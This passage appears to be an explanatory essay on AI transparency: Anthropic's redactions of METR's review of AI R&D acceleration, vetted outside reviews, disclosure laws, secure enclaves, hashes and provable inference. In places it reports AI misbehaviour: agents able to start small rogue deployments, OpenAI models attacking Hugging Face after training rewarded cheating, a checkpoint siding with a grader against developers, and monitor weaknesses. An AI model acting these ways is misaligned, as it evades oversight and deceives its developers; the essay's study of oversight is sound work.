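Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old speed, making nearly two years' worth of its former progress in one year. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not about which models to include. Other reasonable analyses allow anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that isn't public.

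According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, state which of them depended on missing evidence, and list the important gaps in a table, but it found some gaps hard to describe without revealing the redacted material. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must therefore rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

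Much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it. Additional readers are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, because another group might notice a mistake or weigh the same facts differently.

Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divides its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. It did so midway, before METR had reached a conclusion that could be redacted. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed the change. The loss was significant because a promise to devote resources to safety is one of the few things that might distinguish a careful company from its competitors.

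### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". If automated research doubles the pace of progress, the company's policy treats that as an early warning of much faster change. By that point it plans to have stronger security, full logs of its AI development that AI models check for problems, and better alignment tests.

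The private version was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold.

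| When | What readers could learn |
|---|---|
| August 2026, public report | Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August 2026, private report | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Late September, system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Early November, filing to sell shares | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November, METR's assessment | About 2, with wide uncertainty |
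| 4 December, letter to a UK committee | Anthropic broadly agrees with METR |

The system card figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the wording of the filing comes from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

The public sentence in August was true if the central estimate was right, and Anthropic had some grounds for thinking the real figure was lower. But most readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would not guess 1.97. They might guess 1.3 or 1.5, and would not know that the company thought the figure might plausibly have passed 2. There was no apparent safety reason for the vaguer wording. A competitor could learn no more about how to speed up its research from "just below 2" than from "significantly faster", and three months later the company let METR publish a similar number.

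Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guessed about 80%. If progress has doubled, that would mean AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, reads the policy as requiring only that overall progress has doubled and that automation is a plausible cause. On that reading, Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If the policy instead requires AI alone to account for a full doubling, Anthropic has arguably not quite crossed it. Better evidence about the 80% figure might settle the matter, but Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

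Outsiders lacked this information. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who studies the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by 15% to 30% in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi). Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been warning openly about acceleration. Both reactions are understandable, because the warnings were public but outsiders without measurements had no good way to tell a sincere warning from an exaggerated one.

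### The letter to Parliament

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) says the company removed confidential information that is "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. The company refused to give the committee the unredacted assessment or the missing information for the same reason.

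White accepts that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, had said much the same in November. The company deserves credit for admitting this, since it could have presented METR's approval as a substitute for verification by others.

The letter mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to slow frontier development and for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. It also describes METR's findings as serious and says that the committee is right to examine them. This makes the refusal harder to defend, because Members of Parliament can't sensibly set a speed limit without evidence of how fast AI is improving and what drives that improvement.

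Anthropic's worry about committees is reasonable, since they publish most of the evidence they receive, including this letter, and their members change after elections. These are reasons not to send a document, but they don't rule out letting a few members or an adviser read it under supervision. The letter praises Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, which already handles sensitive material, but doesn't say whether the institute has seen the missing evidence or could brief the committee on it. Mowshowitz accepts heavy redaction of the public version if that is what it takes to get an assessment at all, but wants the US Congress to demand the full version.

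### Applying the procedure

The redactions of November 2026 do well on some of the procedure's questions and badly on others.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the company name a specific route to harm? | In part. Competitors could use the details to move faster, but Anthropic does not say how much faster |
| Do others lack the knowledge? | Probably for now, though competitors study the same problems |
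| Do defenders get it privately? | METR did; the parliamentary committee did not |
| Did the company remove only the dangerous part, and mark it? | METR described the important gaps, but the cuts took most of the best evidence |
| Has someone without a commercial stake seen it? | Yes, and METR disagreed with Anthropic in public |
| Does the secrecy end? | The letter gives no date or event |
| Does the same rule apply to flattering facts? | The record is mixed |

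Anthropic has a better case for withholding this material than OpenAI had for its silence about GPT-4. If AI research is accelerating dangerously, a list of the bottlenecks Anthropic has met, with measurements of what relieved them, would accelerate it further. A competitor could use it to skip months of failed experiments. Anthropic did let outsiders with no product to sell read the material for eleven weeks and publish their conclusion that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. Otherwise, nobody else would have learned of the private estimate. A stricter demand for publication might have led Anthropic to refuse them access.

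But Anthropic also profits from keeping secret any detail that would help a competitor, so it could give the same reason for the cuts even if safety played no part. METR recorded the explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but did not endorse it. The safety argument is also much stronger for some of the missing evidence than for the rest. A description of a training bottleneck could help a competitor directly. A competitor would learn little from an estimate of how fast algorithms are improving beyond the fact that faster progress is possible, which it can already learn from METR's published conclusion. Forecasts of a future model's scores fall in between, since they might guide a competitor's investment without showing it how to reach those scores.

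Keeping the bottlenecks and detailed measurements from the public plausibly protects safety, if one accepts that slowing competitors would make the world safer. The vague wording in August was not protective. The refusal to show Parliament anything under any conditions is also unsupported, because a committee is not training a competing model and Anthropic did not explain why a supervised reading would fail.

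An end date for redactions would be easy to add. When models improve twice as fast, technical secrets about how to build them should also go out of date sooner. Anthropic could promise to review each redaction after a year and publish whatever competitors have since discovered, and METR could confirm that it had done so. Anthropic would lose little of its lead, and people could eventually check whether METR had judged the evidence well.

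### Companies with fewer black bars

Anthropic's redactions are well documented because the company let a reviewer see the originals and describe what was missing. This documentation is not evidence that Anthropic hides more than its competitors. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards.

OpenAI has also given outsiders access, though mostly for particular models and incidents. For GPT-5, it answered a list of questions about the assumptions behind METR's assessment, and METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found some and that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting the system in use, though METR has not verified this. OpenAI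 and Google have both disclosed that they accidentally scored a model's written reasoning during training. These disclosures were unflattering for the companies but useful to other developers. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Other companies have sometimes released models without any safety document. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July and published it in August. Because these omissions left no visible redactions, ranking companies by fewest visible redactions would have put all three ahead of Anthropic, whose openness that year led to a public list of its report's weaknesses.

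## How outsiders can check what stays unpublished

If a company can't safely publish something, it can still offer *vetted access*, which means showing the material only to people or bodies that have been checked and that the public has reason to trust. For more than a century, investors have relied on a similar arrangement in which accountants read a company's private books and publish an opinion on them.

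The value of an outside reviewer's opinion depends on the terms of the review. If the company chooses what the reviewer sees and can veto the result, readers learn little more than they would from the company itself.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning traces, and told METR privately how staff used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a confidential report for each company, the companies decided which private facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started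 small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly resistant to security measures.

The companies could not veto the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because earlier agreements had required it to submit some reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only small changes in response. But the companies could remove or disguise any private information about themselves, and METR told readers about a cut only if it thought the missing text was highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that some interesting supporting details were cut without a note. Its assurance that nothing else important was missing therefore depends on its own judgment of importance.

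Any company could also leave without readers finding out, as long as it did so before approving the release of its private information. Readers know that four companies finished, but not whether any others started. If six had started and the two with the worst results had left, a report on the other four could be accurate about each of them and still make the industry look safer than it was. METR could prevent this by naming the participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to take part.

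### What the reviewer sees and who pays

A review can also be too narrow to answer the main question. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the agents' communication from about 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI said in an account published the same day that training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating. Outsiders could therefore check much of what the agents did, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of the cause.

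Apollo Research wants reviewers to examine training itself, because it fears that a model may start to scheme partway through and learn to hide it before anyone tests the finished version. Reviewers would test *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, and could also inspect the training data and the company's responses to warning signs. In Apollo's study of checkpoints from an OpenAI model, a late one sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time in one scenario, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This is good evidence that behaviour can change a lot during training, though here it became more visible. The study needed only checkpoints, but a fuller review would need reasoning traces in bulk, which competitors would value. Apollo suggests keeping the traces on the company's machines and limiting how fast data can leave.

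Reviewers disagree about whether to take companies' money. METR relies mainly on donations and takes only free model access from the companies it assesses. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment. Payment would let more groups do the work, but a reviewer who needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested that companies could pay the reviewer but not choose it. Choosing the reviewer seems to matter more than paying, because a company that can choose whom it pays can look for the most agreeable reviewer.

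The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids this problem because taxpayers fund it. As a government body, it can also handle information about weapons that a company would be unwise to show a private group. But it has no legal power to demand a model, and most of the detailed terms of its access to models are not public. In 2024 it published results for five unnamed models. The results showed that the safeguards were weak, but customers could not tell which products to avoid. It has since named models in some of its reports, including its tests of Mythos Preview.

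| Term | METR's Frontier Risk Report | AISI's tests | Illinois audits from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | Internal models, raw reasoning traces and private information | Models, sometimes before release | Whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted texts |
| Who pays | Donors; companies give free model access | UK taxpayers | The company, whatever the result |
| Who can cut the text | Companies, but only private information about themselves | Depends on agreements that are mostly unpublished | The company, on grounds listed in the law |
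| Whether readers hear about cuts | Only if METR thinks they are highly relevant | Depends on the same agreements | Yes, as far as the secret allows |
| Whether a company can leave silently | Yes | It can decline to take part | No |

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists AISI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the outside organisations that have tested the company's models. In a pilot programme in spring 2026, three research institutions designed their own studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* explains that they worked through the company's own tool, which analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. The researchers could choose questions that Anthropic might not have asked, but they depended on its tool for the answers. Usage data also doesn't help anyone check the company's claims about unreleased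 models.

### What the law requires

All these reviews were voluntary, but laws in three US states and the European Union now require some disclosure. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of their requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect in January 2027.

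A company can cite trade secrets under all three. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, SB 53 lets developers make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same grounds for New York, plus compliance with other laws. Companies must describe and justify their redactions where possible and keep the original text for five years. This is stricter than the current practice of companies that give no reason. But a redaction that protects only a trade secret is also lawful, so a lawful redaction does not necessarily protect safety.

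| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; the Commission's powers since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
| What happens to the unredacted text | The company keeps it for five years | The company keeps it for five years | The company keeps it for five years and shows it to an auditor | Companies that signed the Code give their safety framework to the European AI Office |
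| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, though the Code often calls for outside evaluators |

The states differ most in who can check a company's reason for redacting text. In California the Attorney General can sue, but nobody outside the company routinely compares the published text with the original. An earlier draft of the state's law, SB 53, would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described the December 2025 version of New York's law as requiring companies to hire an auditor and let state officials see unredacted safety protocols. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It is closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and has no audit requirement.

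Illinois has the best test of the three. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor read unredacted versions of everything the company publishes to comply. The audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the redaction rule, so the auditor should check whether the redactions were necessary. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The company may forbid note-taking and make the auditor work on its premises.

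The Illinois law still leaves the company considerable control. The company chooses the auditor and can redact the audit report before sending it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. In principle, it could redact the auditor's criticism of its other redactions, though it would have to justify that redaction too. The auditor also checks the company mainly against its own safety plan, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that has to hire an auditor.

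The deadlines for incident reports are short, but the reporting requirement is narrow. In Illinois, stolen weights or a loss of control count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm usually has to result from a *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. California uses nearly the same definition. Probably neither law would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, in which nobody was hurt. The 72 hours begin only when the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company that detects an incident late can still report it on time.

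Companies must also tell state officials about the risks of models they use internally. New York requires summaries of any assessments of these risks every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Illinois has a similar rule and exempts the summaries from freedom-of-information requests. These rules provide some of the confidential reporting on unreleased models that Delaney and Acharya wanted, but a summary leaves out the evidence an official would need to check it.

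The EU relies more on officials than on published documents. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused to. Signatories report to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. They need to publish only summaries, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them.

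Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers cannot use trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information from the Commission, which must keep trade secrets confidential. The Commission can therefore test a company's claim much more thoroughly than the public can, if it has enough skilled staff and uses its powers. An amendment to the EU AI Act in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems but left these powers in place.

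The state laws are less secure. Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override all three. In preparation for a federal system, Illinois lets companies comply with its law by following federal rules that the state has recognised as equivalent or stricter. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the duty to justify redactions would disappear.

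### A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Some claims can be checked without showing a reviewer the secret. In summer 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the model's weights, using questions that Google couldn't read. This setup addresses the problem with FrontierMath, where readers had to trust OpenAI's promise not to train on the questions. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the test the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary "frontier class" model, although Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in a family from 2025.

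Google and AVERI used a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. They first agreed on the program the enclave would run. The hardware produced an *attestation*, a signed statement identifying that program, so each side could check that the other had not changed it. Google sent encrypted weights and AVERI sent encrypted questions. The enclave ran the model, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

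The program can contain trade secrets, because it shows how the model works. The designers therefore hid some parts of the code but allowed those parts to use only approved functions, none of which can reach the network. A reviewer can then be confident, without reading the hidden code, that it won't send the questions to the company.

MINT Research reports that the test fell short of this design. Rebuilding the model entirely from publicly available components was too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The encryption increased the computing needed by less than 5%, but the legal agreements and code review took much more effort. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score, so customers learned nothing from the test about how safe the model was. The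 test did show that the method can work on a small model running on one chip.

### Fixing a document with a hash

A much simpler method can show that a company hasn't changed a secret document. A hash function, which NIST also used to scramble the seeds for its elliptic curves, turns a document of any length into a short string called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash. Changing even one letter of the document gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two documents with the same hash.

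Suppose a company removes the sentence "We estimate that AI has made our research 1.9 times faster" from the public version of a private report. It can print the sentence's hash in its place. Two years later, when the estimate is no longer sensitive, the company publishes the sentence, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the printed one. If the company has changed 1.9 to 1.5, the hashes won't match.

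A hash of the sentence alone would not keep the secret for long. A reader who guessed the wording could try every value from 0.0 to 9.9, which is only 100 attempts, and see which one gave the published hash. The company should add a random number to the sentence before hashing it, and keep the number with the original. If the number is 128 bits long, a reader would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each guess. When the company reveals the sentence, it reveals the number too. It can also hash each redacted passage separately, so it can release one without the others.

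When a company publishes a report, it could include a hash of the file it keeps private, which takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing. This would make the five-year retention rules more useful, because an investigator could confirm that the file the company later produces is the one it had when it published the report. A reviewer could also publish the hash of the version it read, so that nobody could later substitute a different one unnoticed.

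But a hash can't show that the sentence was true, or that the company put all the important evidence in the report before hashing it. It also can't make the company reveal the text, and if the company refuses on the promised date, readers will know only that it broke its promise.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Customers of a hosted model receive only text, so they can't tell which model wrote it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high, cutting the time a model spends reasoning, or reusing an answer to a similar question. Auditors have the same problem, because the model that passed a test may not be the one the company sells.

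The company or an auditor could sign a record containing the model's name, the time, and hashes of the question and answer. *Verifiable AI inference* (vrypan, 2026) points out that this proves only that the signer says the named model produced the answer. That is enough for many purposes if people trust the signer.

*Provable inference* removes the need for that trust. (*Inference* means running a trained model to get an answer.) The company first publishes a *commitment*, which fixes the weights as a hash fixes a document but doesn't reveal them. In the notation of *Sable* (2026), the company then proves that

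*y = F(W, x, r)*,

where *y* is the answer, *x* the question, *W* the committed weights and *r* a number that fixes the model's random choices. The company must not choose *r*, or it could keep trying numbers until the model gave an answer it liked. *F* is the exact calculation that the model performs.

Suppose a hospital buys access to a model that an auditor has tested. The auditor confirms that the tested weights match the company's published commitment. When the hospital asks a question, the company sends back the answer with a proof that it came from those weights. The hospital can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. If the company had used a cheaper model that gave a different answer, it could not have produced a valid proof.

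Anyone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that *A × B = C*, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion steps. A faster test is to choose a random column *v* of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare *A(Bv)* with *Cv*, which takes about 3 million steps. If *C* is wrong, this test detects the error at least half the time. Twenty tests with fresh random columns take about 60 million steps and miss a wrong answer less than once in a million. Cryptographic proofs use more elaborate checks that also keep the weights hidden.

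The proofs take little computation to check but a lot to produce. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype the company built with outside researchers. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving an answer has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If an answer costs one cent to compute, a proof would therefore add roughly 70 to 95 cents.

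A company could reduce the cost by signing every answer but proving only a random 1% of them, which someone else selects afterwards. That would add about 70% to 95% to its computing bill. If it secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, 100 proofs would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of revealing it. But a single substitution, such as in an important medical case, would probably go undetected.

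Another technical obstacle is that proofs work with exact whole numbers, while models use approximate decimals that different chips may round differently. *Sable* requires the company to serve customers a precisely defined whole-number version of the model. *FlashProve-Next* aims to cover the model that companies actually run, while also hiding design details such as the number of layers.

Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help enforce limits on the pace of AI development. They might show that an answer came from an approved model, but not that the company has no other model running elsewhere. They also can't show that an answer is correct, that the model is safe, or how the company trained it. A proof that covers only the model's calculation doesn't verify the filters around it. Proofs are most useful for showing that a reviewer's findings apply to the product customers use, so their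 value depends on the quality of the review.

### Trusting the reviewers

Technical methods therefore still leave the public dependent on a few organisations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since March 2023. Twelve cover OpenAI or Anthropic models, and METR did these in partnership with the developers. The other three cover open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could test without permission. A company that publishes no weights and invites no reviewer can largely avoid such evaluations.

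The reviewers are also less independent than they look. METR receives some of its funding from AISI and advises the European AI Office under a contract. The three may still disagree, but a mistake in METR's methods could affect all their conclusions. If each reviewer misses a serious problem 30% of the time, three independent reviewers would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if the company's records omit the problem in 10% of cases, reviewers who rely on those records will all miss it at least 10% of the time, however many there are. More reviewers help most if some of them collect their own evidence, by testing models or interviewing staff.

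A reviewer may also become too friendly with the companies it reviews. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That is a fair criticism of voluntary reviews, although METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times and kept its access. Money is less of a problem for METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, according to its *Updates*. But it still depends on companies for access, and only a legal right to see the evidence would change that.

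Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the most restricted of which keeps information within a small group. METR also had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can reduce the risk by making reviewers work on the company's computers, but strict limits on notes and time also make it harder for reviewers to find mistakes. Such restrictions are reasonable for copies of a model's weights or a working attack method, but incident counts and test scores need much less protection.

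Readers who can't see the evidence can still check whether a reviewer publishes its scope, lists the evidence the company refused to provide, and states clearly which conclusions depend on missing text. If the company also published a hash of each passage it cut and a date for releasing it, readers could later confirm that the released text was the original and judge whether the reviewer had been right to call it unimportant. After several such releases, they could calculate how often the reviewer's judgement had been sound. Nobody outside these reviews can currently do that for METR, AISI or any other reviewer.
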